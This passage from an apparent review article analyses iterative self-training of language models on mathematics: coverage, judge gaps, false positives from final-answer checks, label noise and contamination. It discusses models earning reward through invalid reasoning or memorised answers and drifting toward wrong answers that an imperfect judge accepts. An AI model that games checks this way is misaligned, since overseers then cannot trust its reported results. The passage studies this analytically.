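The simplest way to get there is to sample $N$ responses per prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on the results. The number of samples required depends on the coverage coefficient,

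$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{M_0(s^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

A response with probability 0.01 takes 100 draws to appear, on average, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the average number of draws needed to get the model's favourite response. If that response has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 51, and the second half contributes 50 of that.

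Huang and colleagues' main guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, this method produces an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened model from a total of

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. They assume that one of these models exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected responses. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses from $M_0$ and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$.

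The analysis covers one round, but it suggests that accuracy would level off over further rounds at the share of problems on which the starting model's most probable response, $s^*(x)$, is correct. Once a round of training gives $s^*(x)$ more than half the probability, it is also the new model's most probable response, so another round has the same target.

The judge still affects how high that plateau is. A final-answer check trains the model towards a correct solution to every training problem it can solve at all, rather than towards the response it rates highest. Huang and colleagues found that with 50 samples per problem, their models almost always produced at least one correct answer. This means little on the multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would often succeed, but on GSM8K and MATH it means that an exact check could have found many correct solutions that the model's own ratings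 missed.

Huang and colleagues tested sharpening by training small models on the most probable of 50 responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's relative gain in accuracy over the original model's greedy decoding was 19.2% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's gain on MATH was 8.9%, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

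They also tried selecting responses by probability without any training. Accuracy usually levelled off at 10 or 20 samples, and sometimes fell with more. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, this happened because short responses tend to be more probable, so the selection favoured answers with too little reasoning. This is a fault of using probability as the judge, since a final-answer check does not favour short solutions.

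Exploration can also overcome low coverage in some cases. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, a version of DPO that rewards the model for exploring new responses. The number of samples XPO needs depends on the structure of the set of possible models instead of on $C_{\text{cov}}$. For a simple class of linear models, exploration reduces this number from exponential to polynomial in the number of features. They give no comparable example for transformers, but the result suggests that some plateaus come from how a method samples as well as from the limits of the starting model.

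### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a judge can contribute in one round. Let $J(M)$ be the accuracy of model $M$, and let $M[g]$ be the distribution that results from reweighting the model's solutions by the scores of judge $g$. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(M, g) = J(M[g]) - J(M).$$

If the judge only accepts or rejects, this is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions, averaged over problems. Training then has to reproduce the reweighted distribution. If its accuracy misses by at most $\varepsilon$, the round improves the model by at least

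$$J(M_{t+1}) - J(M_t) \geq \text{gap}(M_t, g) - \varepsilon.$$

A round can stall because the judge no longer picks out better solutions, or because training on those better solutions does not improve the model.

Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning before judging its own solutions correct or incorrect. The gaps started at between 1.8 and 4.1 points, and all shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged without writing any reasoning, its gap vanished after one round. The gaps also closed on MATH.

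The first round's gain can also be inflated. The two smaller models improved by more than their gaps because fine-tuning taught them to give answers in the required format. A model needs to learn the format only once, which may partly explain a large first gain followed by a plateau.

These results seem to support a common cause, but the gap also depends on the judge. If a model solves a problem with probability $p > 0$, an exact check accepts only correct solutions, so the gap on that problem is $1-p$. The 7-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 53.2%, so an exact check could add up to 46.8 points, minus the share of problems the model can never solve. Its own verdicts added only 4.1 points. When a self-judged gap closes, the judge may no longer be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones. With an exact check, the gap on the training problems closes only when the model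 always solves every problem it can solve at all. If accuracy levels off earlier, the cause must be the sampling, the training or a failure to generalise to the test problems.

### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to several rounds. In their setup, the reward is the current model's log-probability, and each round trains on $n$ pairs of responses with a loss similar to DPO's. They measure the starting model by $\kappa_0$, which has the same formula as $C_{\text{cov}}$. With high probability, the model after $T$ rounds satisfies

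$$\Pr_x\big[M_T(s_T^*(x) \mid x) \leq 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{(T-1)/2}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}},$$

where $s_T^*(x)$ is the most probable response under $M_T$ and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its own favourite response on any prompt. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite response and the runner-up. Fu and colleagues assume that both are positive, that the regularisation parameter $\beta$ is small enough, and that the set of possible models contains the best solution to the training objective.

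The bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. They also think the exponential decay explains why models in earlier self-rewarding experiments improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. Since $c$ covers every model in the run, including the first, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. This limits the $\kappa_0$ term to at most $1/\sqrt{c}$, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. For example, if $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, the numerator of the bound is at most 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. To show that more rounds can make up for a very poor starting model, the theorem would need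 a $c$ that covers only the later models, and a proof, rather than an assumption, that those models become confident.

The guarantee also concerns only the model's confidence, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer satisfies it as well as one that is confident in the right answer. Rounds may therefore reduce the starting model's uncertainty without correcting its mistakes, as sharpening also predicts.

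### Different starting models under the same check

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) varied the starting model and training method in *Progress or Regress?* but always used a final-answer check on GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned each model on the datasets' own solutions. In each later round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct ones, used DPO on both correct and incorrect ones, or alternated between the two methods. The table gives each method's best accuracy across all rounds.

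| Model | Dataset | After first fine-tuning (%) | Repeated SFT (%) | Repeated DPO (%) | Alternating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | GSM8K | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MATH | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |

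Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Repeated SFT on GSM8K raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy by 12.3 points and LLaMA3-8B's by only 2.7. The judge and problems were the same, so the difference must come from the models. LLaMA2-7B, the weaker model, still finished well behind.

Wu and colleagues propose that whether repeated DPO or repeated SFT works better depends on how often the model already answers correctly. They estimate this as the share of correct answers among the model's samples on the test set. Across three models and four datasets, which included commonsense questions and programming as well as mathematics, repeated DPO beat repeated SFT in all eight cases where this share exceeded 0.5 and lost in all four where it did not. They formulated the rule after seeing these results, so it needs testing on new models. Some of the estimates also look odd.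 For example, LLaMA2-7B's share on MATH is 0.167, nearly three times its greedy accuracy of 5.9%, although random sampling usually does no better than greedy decoding.

They also report that solutions became less varied and that performance on problems unlike the training data declined, even as pass@1 rose. They call this self-improvement reversal. It occurred under an exact check, so a learned judge's mistakes can't have caused it.

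### How solutions lose variety

In theory, filtering by correctness preserves the mix of correct solutions, but training on a finite sample can lose some methods. Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and 10% use a diagram. If a round yields four correct solutions, there is a 66% chance that all four use algebra ($0.9^4$). Training on them makes diagrams rarer, and once a method disappears, only what the model learns from other problems can bring it back. With 26 correct solutions, the chance that all of them use algebra drops to 6%. Variety should therefore disappear fastest on hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce.

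Zeng and colleagues tracked this loss in their nine-round experiment with Mistral-7B on MATH, drawing 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1.0 in each round. Besides pass@k, they measured the chance that $k$ samples contain at least $S$ different correct solutions, and the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions. They compared a judge that only checked the final answer with one that also used a process reward model, a learned judge that scores each step. The lowest step score served as the model's score for the whole solution.

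When solutions were filtered by answer alone, the share of distinct equations fell sharply. Adding the process reward model prevented this. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering by answer alone tends to select similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps favours different kinds of good reasoning. The chance of finding several different correct solutions rose at first and later declined, and pass@k ended near the level of a model they had fine-tuned only on the human-written solutions.

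This result partly supports the view that plateaus arise under any judge, because solutions became less varied even though every accepted answer was correct. But changing the judge also changed how much variety survived, so the loss of variety depends partly on the judge. The combination that included a learned judge did better here. Accuracy gains still shrank over the rounds under both judges, so a lack of variety probably wasn't the only limit.

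Zeng and colleagues' method, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature and the reward threshold between rounds. It tests different settings on a small set of training problems and chooses the settings that yield many correct solutions without accepting too many wrong ones. If a model writes 64 solutions and 16 are correct, accepting all 64 gives more correct examples than accepting only two correct ones, but three quarters of the training data would be wrong. B-STaR reached higher accuracy than methods with fixed settings on GSM8K and MATH, and its pass@32 kept improving. Tu and colleagues' results from later rounds at a higher temperature also fit the idea that more varied samples help, although the differences were small. Because B-STaR changes both sampling and selection, its advantage can't be credited to sampling alone.

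### Does training make models overconfident?

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examine another possible drawback of training only on correct solutions. After the model solves a problem, they ask it whether its answer is correct and use the relative probability of "yes" as its confidence. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

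The EpiCaR paper compares its method with STaR over three rounds on MATH. Like STaR, EpiCaR uses an exact check and trains on correct solutions, but it adds a second task in which the model labels its right and wrong solutions "yes" or "no".

| Model | Accuracy: base (%) | STaR (%) | EpiCaR (%) | ECE: base | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
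| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Yeom and colleagues argue that STaR makes models overconfident by never training them on failed attempts, but their evidence supports a much weaker claim. Calibration worsened sharply in Qwen-3-4B, a little in Qwen-3-1.7B, and hardly at all in the three Llama models, where STaR also barely changed accuracy. It improved slightly in Qwen-3-8B, which gained the most accuracy from STaR.

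EpiCaR had a lower ECE than STaR for all but the two smallest of the six models. Training with an exact check therefore doesn't have to make larger models less well calibrated, since it can also use the solutions that the check marks wrong.

Overconfidence could matter more when the model grades itself, because a model that accepts too many of its own mistakes produces worse training data. But a self-judge mainly needs to rank right solutions above wrong ones, and Qwen-3-4B got better at this under STaR even as its calibration worsened. Its AUROC, the chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

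### Fresh samples and new problems

If stale data limit progress, sampling more often should help. Zeng and colleagues favour short rounds that keep the optimizer's state, which brings the method close to online learning. They cite earlier work by Shao and colleagues in which frequent resampling worked better than training on one large batch.

Swamy and colleagues give a more controlled comparison in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, although it concerns summarisation with a learned reward model, not mathematics. They trained the open Pythia language models with DPO on a fixed set of human preferences. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, drew 25 new summaries per prompt, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people.

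| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model (%) | Win rate, 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the fixed preferences | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on new samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the fixed preferences, then on new samples | 59.3 | 59.4 |

New samples raised each model's win rate by about 6 points without new human preferences. The smaller model gained more from them than from a second pass over the fixed preferences. For the larger model, running DPO on the fixed preferences first did not help further.

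This is surprising because Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches should give the same result if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of preferences. Fresh samples add no information about what people prefer, so something else must explain the difference.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is simpler than generating one. A limited set of preferences may be enough to learn a simple rule for recognising a good response, even if it is too small to teach the model directly how to write one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well under simple rules. They find less support for the idea that fresh samples merely make optimisation easier.

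If this explanation is correct, the benefit of new samples depends on the judge, which weakens the view that plateaus are unrelated to the judge. Comparing a final answer with a key is a very simple rule that doesn't have to be learned. New samples might be at least as useful with this check as with a learned reward model, but the experiment didn't test this.

The effect of the supply of problems is harder to assess. Song, Zeng, Wu, Yeom and their colleagues didn't add new problems in later rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving over a long run that repeated few questions, but it is also a much larger model and was trained with a different algorithm. A direct test could split the 7,500 MATH training problems into three groups of 2,500. One model would train on the same group for three rounds and another on a new group each round, with the same check and number of samples. If repetition causes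 the plateau, the second model should keep improving on test problems for longer.

### Can the judge be a second cause?

The shared limits could explain why accuracy levels off everywhere without ruling out a further effect from the judge. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the judge accepts right solutions with probability $u$ and wrong ones with probability $v$. After filtering, the share of right solutions is $pu/(pu+(1-p)v)$, which makes the generation-verification gap

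$$\frac{p(1-p)(u-v)}{pu+(1-p)v}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the model, and it is zero under any judge if the model always fails or always succeeds. If the judge accepts wrong solutions as readily as right ones, the factor $u-v$ is zero. Progress can stop for either reason, and the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

A learned judge can become less useful over the rounds even if it never changes. For example, 40% of the model's solutions to a problem might be right, 20% might contain a mistake that the judge always misses, and 40% might contain one that it always catches. If the model learns to match the accepted solutions perfectly, its accuracy rises to 67%. In the next round the judge accepts everything, so accuracy stays there. With an exact check, accuracy would have risen to 100% in the first round. Both runs level off after one round, but the run with the learned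 judge stops at 67% because of the judge's errors. If those errors were random, they would do less harm, because the judge would usually catch a wrong solution in some later round.

Song and colleagues partly separated the two causes in an experiment. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on GSM8K, using either the correct answers or the 72-billion-parameter model as a fixed judge. Pass@k for large $k$ fell over the rounds with the larger model as judge, as it had when the model judged itself, but it did not fall with the correct answers. They attribute the difference to the model gradually concentrating on wrong answers that the imperfect judge accepts. Because the starting model and dataset were the same, this is good evidence that a judge can add a problem of its own.

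An exact check doesn't always preserve variety, since both Zeng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues saw variety decline under one. Their measures were partly different, and a model can lose several ways of solving a problem and still solve it at least once in $k$ attempts. Zeng and colleagues also saw pass@k fall late in training, but from an earlier peak and over nine rounds. The loss may therefore be slower under an exact check than under a judge that accepts wrong answers. Whether the changes in pass@k show that models learn to solve new problems is a separate dispute.

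Those who think exact checks behave differently can accept all the shared limits and still point to two differences. First, when progress plateaus under an exact check, the model can still learn from every unsolved training problem, so more samples can turn up useful solutions. Under a learned judge, more samples may also turn up more wrong solutions that the judge accepts, as happened when Cobbe and colleagues searched through more than 400 samples with their verifier. Second, gold reward declines under learned reward models. A limited starting model and a scarcity of new solutions don't explain this decline, although overfitting might.

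## The view that the final-answer check is itself an imperfect proxy

The final-answer check ignores everything before the answer, so it is only a proxy if the goal of training is valid reasoning that also works on new problems. Training could then widen the gap between proxy and gold reward, as it does with a learned reward model, even if the answer key has no mistakes. The problem is more serious if many accepted solutions are false positives, with correct answers but invalid reasoning, and if their share grows over the rounds.

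### How many false positives to expect

For a given problem, let $v$ now stand for the share of a model's samples that reason validly, and $g$ for the chance that an invalid sample still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always reaches the right answer, the share of false positives among accepted solutions is

$$f = \frac{(1-v)\,g}{v + (1-v)\,g}.$$

| Valid samples, $v$ | False positives if $g = 0.2$ | False positives if $g = 0.02$ |
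|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 66% |

A blind guess among five options gives $g = 0.2$. If the answer can be any number, 0.02 is more plausible. Either way, false positives are most common on problems the model can barely solve, which are also the most useful problems for later rounds.

Drawing more samples adds more of these problems to the training set. Suppose the model has no valid way to solve a problem and $g = 0.02$. A single attempt passes the check 2% of the time, but at least one of 32 attempts passes 48% of the time. The problem then counts as solved, although every accepted solution to it is invalid.

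Limiting the number of solutions per problem similarly gives more weight to solutions to hard problems, which are the least reliable. Suppose a model samples 32 solutions each to an easy problem with $v = 0.8$ and a hard one with $v = 0.02$, both with $g = 0.02$. About 26 solutions to the easy problem and one or two to the hard one are accepted, and 2.8% of the total are false positives. ReST-EM's limit of 10 solutions per problem would remove most of the solutions to the easy problem and raise the share of false positives to 6%.

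### What the STaR and ReST-EM experiments showed

Zelikman and colleagues found that $g$ varies considerably between tasks. On addition problems, a mistake in the written steps almost always led to a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, guessing is right about 20% of the time, and simple shortcuts, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30% without any reasoning.

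These figures allow a rough estimate of the false positives in STaR's training data. GPT-J started with an accuracy of 36.6% on CommonsenseQA. If $g$ was between 0.2 and 0.3, 43% to 74% of its correct answers rested on invalid reasoning. At the final accuracy of 72.5%, the same values of $g$ imply a share of only 9% to 16%. But the model may also have learned better shortcuts during training, which would raise $g$ and make the final share higher than this estimate.

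Zelikman and colleagues chose 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the explanations. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original model's, which is some evidence that training on answers improved the reasoning. But the workers also preferred the trained model's explanations to human-written ones, so they may have been rewarding fluency. Some explanations with correct answers stated that the chosen option had the property in the question without saying why.

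Sampling at a higher temperature gave GPT-J more right answers with wrong reasoning. In the addition task, its written steps degenerated into nonsense and progress stopped. Yet ReST-EM worked well at a temperature of 0.7. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that false positives make up a larger share of accepted solutions when a model rarely reasons validly. With $g = 0.02$, that share would be 39% for a model that reasons validly 3% of the time, roughly GPT-J's level on GSM8K, and 3% for a model that does so 40% of the time, closer to PaLM 2-L's level on MATH.

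It also explains why the hints that Singh and colleagues tried were risky. A model that has the answer in its prompt can copy it regardless of its reasoning, so $g$ is close to 1 and the check accepts nearly everything. The share of false positives is about $1-v$, the same as with no check.

### Audits of correct answers

For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the earliest mistake in solutions by twelve open models. Half of the solutions for each dataset had correct final answers, and the table covers only those. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain olympiad-level problems.

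| Dataset | Correct-answer solutions | With an error in the reasoning | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8 |

The pattern matches the formula, since harder problems lower $v$. Zheng and colleagues balanced the sample to avoid relying too heavily on the weakest or strongest models, so these are not the rates for any one model. They also discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts could not agree, and flawed solutions may have been overrepresented among the discarded ones. The GSM8K rate is based on only seven errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

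The MATH figure implies a surprisingly high $g$. If a model reaches the right answer on half of the problems and 18.8% of those solutions are invalid, then $v$ is 0.41 and $g$ is 0.16, close to the 0.20 expected from guessing among five options. Few models could guess a MATH answer that often, so many of the errors are probably small enough that the solution still reaches the right answer.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such errors by type. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, with the final-answer check as the only reward, and four annotators examined the check's false positives. The most common type, with 34 of 131 instances, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as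 cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 instances, which they call miracle steps, the model wrote a correct result that did not follow from anything before it.

These errors don't harm training equally. Dividing by $x$ without checking that it is nonzero gives the right answer on most new problems, so a model can learn to do this and still improve on a test set. Cancelling digits in a fraction almost always gives a wrong answer. A single false-positive rate counts both errors equally, so it can overstate the damage to test accuracy while correctly measuring how much of the reasoning is invalid.

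Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a stricter definition of a false positive, which let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. They still found false positives in every model and sampling method they tested, and more on harder problems. On AIME competition problems, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower false-positive rate than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Specialised training seems to have mattered more than size. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives limit self-improvement because the model mainly learns answers from them, but they did not train any models to test this.

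Newer models still reach some correct answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their trained Qwen model had reached the right answer only by invalid reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with invalid reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with invalid reasoning. These rates are unusually high because the questions were selected for having led a model to invalid reasoning. In physics, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 154 solutions with correct answers that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. They found reasoning errors in 24 of them (16%).

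False positives also distort pass@k when $k$ is large. After Mang and colleagues' training, Qwen3-4B produced at least one valid solution in 1,024 attempts on only 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems, according to an automated judge. The score was 31.2 points higher when only the final answer had to be right. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

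### Wrong keys and rejected right answers

The check can also be wrong about the answer itself. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain a serious error, which would mean up to about 150 bad problems in the training set and 26 in the test set. A perfect solver would then score about 98%. Errors of this size can matter when comparing frontier models, but they can't explain why the runs in earlier sections levelled off at around 80%.

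Answer keys for harder problems may be much less reliable. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found few signs of this in mathematics. In under 1% of cases, the experts found no mistake in a solution whose answer didn't match the key, and most of these cases involved olympiad-level problems.

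The effect of a wrong answer key depends on the training method. If the key gives a wrong answer to a problem, ReST-EM and STaR without hints discard correct solutions and train on a wrong one only if the model happens to reach the same wrong answer. With hints, STaR puts the wrong answer in the prompt and trains on the reasoning the model writes to reach it. Iterative RPO instead marks correct solutions as rejected and trains against them. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, this could happen even if the model never reached the wrong answer, because they added the human-written solution to the accepted ones.

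A check can also reject a right answer because of its format. Suppose it accepts the same fraction $u$ of solutions that end in the right answer, whether their reasoning is valid or not. This multiplies the numerator of $f$ and both terms in its denominator by $u$, which cancels, so the trainer loses data but the share of false positives stays the same. With preference pairs, however, a correct solution in the wrong format can be labeled as the rejected one, and the model then learns partly how to write answers the program can parse.

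Random mistakes in the check only weaken the training signal. If the check accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, the expected reward is $1-b$ for a right answer and $a$ for a wrong one, a difference of $1-a-b$. Right answers earn more on average as long as $a+b$ is less than 1. An error in the answer key is worse because it causes the same mistake on the same problem in every round.

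### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how robust training is to this kind of error. They trained with GRPO and the final-answer check on 2,048 problems, and replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. On those problems, the check rewarded that wrong answer and penalised the correct one.

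Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as they did with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. On mathematics problems, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, so it apparently learned the wrong answers just as easily.

This robustness to wrong labels makes it unlikely that the few errors in GSM8K's answer key do much damage. It also raises doubts about how much Qwen was learning from the labels. Even with 70% of them wrong, 614 problems still had correct labels, far more than Qwen needed in another of Rahman and colleagues' experiments. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from training on eight problems, and a run with 2,048 problems did no better at the same point in training.

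Rahman and colleagues also cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as rewards based on the true answers, and that methods which succeed on one model family often fail on others. A random reward carries no information about which solutions are right, so any gain from it must have another source. Training may make the model use an answer format or reasoning style it had already acquired in pretraining. Koh and colleagues' STaR run with only about 550 solutions is consistent with this explanation.

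If a Qwen model improves almost regardless of the reward, finding that an exact check and a learned judge work equally well on it reveals little about either. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining rather than to anything inherent in Qwen. After they trained a Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on written-out reasoning, it also improved when 70% of the labels were wrong.

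### Answers the model may already know

Memory is another possible source of gains. Many benchmark problems and their answers are on the web, so a model may have seen them in pretraining, which researchers call contamination. Mang and colleagues tested for this by making the model answer without any reasoning and looking at its 64 most probable answers. Across four benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

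On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time, so the model clearly had some information. But having the right answer among 64 candidates is a loose test of memory. A model could also narrow down the answer using cues in the problem, such as those that suggest its likely size. Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributes significantly, but describe its link to miracle steps as correlational.

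If a model has memorized a problem's answer, it can reason incorrectly and still receive the full reward by writing that answer at the end. The final-answer check then reinforces the habit of ignoring the reasoning. This habit raises the score on test problems whose answers the model has also memorized, but it doesn't help with new problems.

A benchmark written after pretraining avoids this difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the original model's training data ended, the trained version did clearly better when a solution needed both a correct answer and reasoning that an LLM judge accepted. At least some of its gain therefore wasn't recall. On MATH-500, the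 original model already solved most problems within a few tries, and Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the problems were easy for it or had been in its pretraining data.

### Does the share of false positives grow?

Training would be overoptimizing the check if answer accuracy kept rising while the share of all samples with valid reasoning stalled or fell. That share can rise even when false positives, meaning correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, make up a growing fraction of correct answers. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while false positives grow from 10% to 30% of correct answers, the share of samples with valid reasoning rises from 45% to 49%. If false positives grew to 40% instead, it would fall to 42%.

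On a single problem, the check gives valid solutions and false positives the same reward, so a perfect round of training keeps them in the same proportion. The next round depends on how the false positives arose. If they reached the right answer by luck, the check will reject most of the invalid samples next time. With $v = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, the valid share then rises to 36% after one round, 74% after two and 93% after three. But if the flawed reasoning reliably gives the right answer on that problem, every later sample passes and the valid share stays at 36%. Reusing the same problems makes this more likely, because training on a solution also teaches the model the problem's final answer.

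Neither case increases the share of false positives on a given problem. The share across the whole training set could still grow as later rounds add harder problems, which have higher false-positive rates. Flawed solutions could also spread if they are easier to imitate than valid ones.

Wen and colleagues argue that training on answers alone favours valid reasoning. Their theorem concerns the advantages that GRPO assigns to solutions. If valid reasoning always reaches the right answer and the group of samples is large, the average advantages are

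$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-v)(1-g)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{invalid}] = -\frac{v\,(1-g)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative whenever $g$ is below 1 and the model produces both valid and invalid solutions. Wen and colleagues conclude that the probability of valid reasoning rises steadily.

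With $v = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, the average advantage is 1.60 for valid solutions and −0.18 for invalid ones. But false positives, the invalid solutions with right answers, also have an advantage of 1.60. The average for invalid solutions is negative only because those with wrong answers have an advantage of −0.62. Training can therefore shift the model from invalid reasoning that gives wrong answers to invalid reasoning that gives right ones, which raises $g$. As $g$ approaches 1, both averages approach zero and training stops favouring valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $g$ to fall instead, but their theorem doesn't show this. They acknowledge that training may reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to give right answers.

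Their measurements are more encouraging than the theorem alone. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 problems and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning at different stages of training. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard problems. The false-positive share therefore fell as accuracy rose, which is the opposite of overoptimization. In places, though, the answers improved faster than the reasoning. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easy training problems right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws.

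The main weakness of this evidence is the judge, which could overrate the rigour of a model that has learned to write longer or tidier solutions. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Their run also used reinforcement learning with frequent fresh samples, whereas STaR and iterative RPO train for much longer on each batch, which gives a model more chance to memorise.

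Rahman and colleagues' runs on eight problems come closer to showing the final-answer check fail as a proxy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. At those steps, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and Qwen 29.7, though they had started from different scores. An LLM judge also found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often. Llama seems to have learned the eight answers without learning how to reach them, so its reward stopped being informative early on. Its test accuracy had still risen, so the proxy and gold rewards differed widely but did not move in opposite directions.

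No study has directly measured how the rate of false positives changes over rounds of training. Pang, Singh and Wu and their colleagues tracked answer accuracy from round to round, which can't distinguish a valid solution from a false positive. Experts could instead read a random sample of accepted solutions from each round. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 19% to 25% between two rounds, they would need to read about 740 solutions from each. Four rounds would require fewer than 3,000 solutions, which is less than the 3,400 that experts labelled for ProcessBench.

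## Experiments that change the judge and keep the rest fixed

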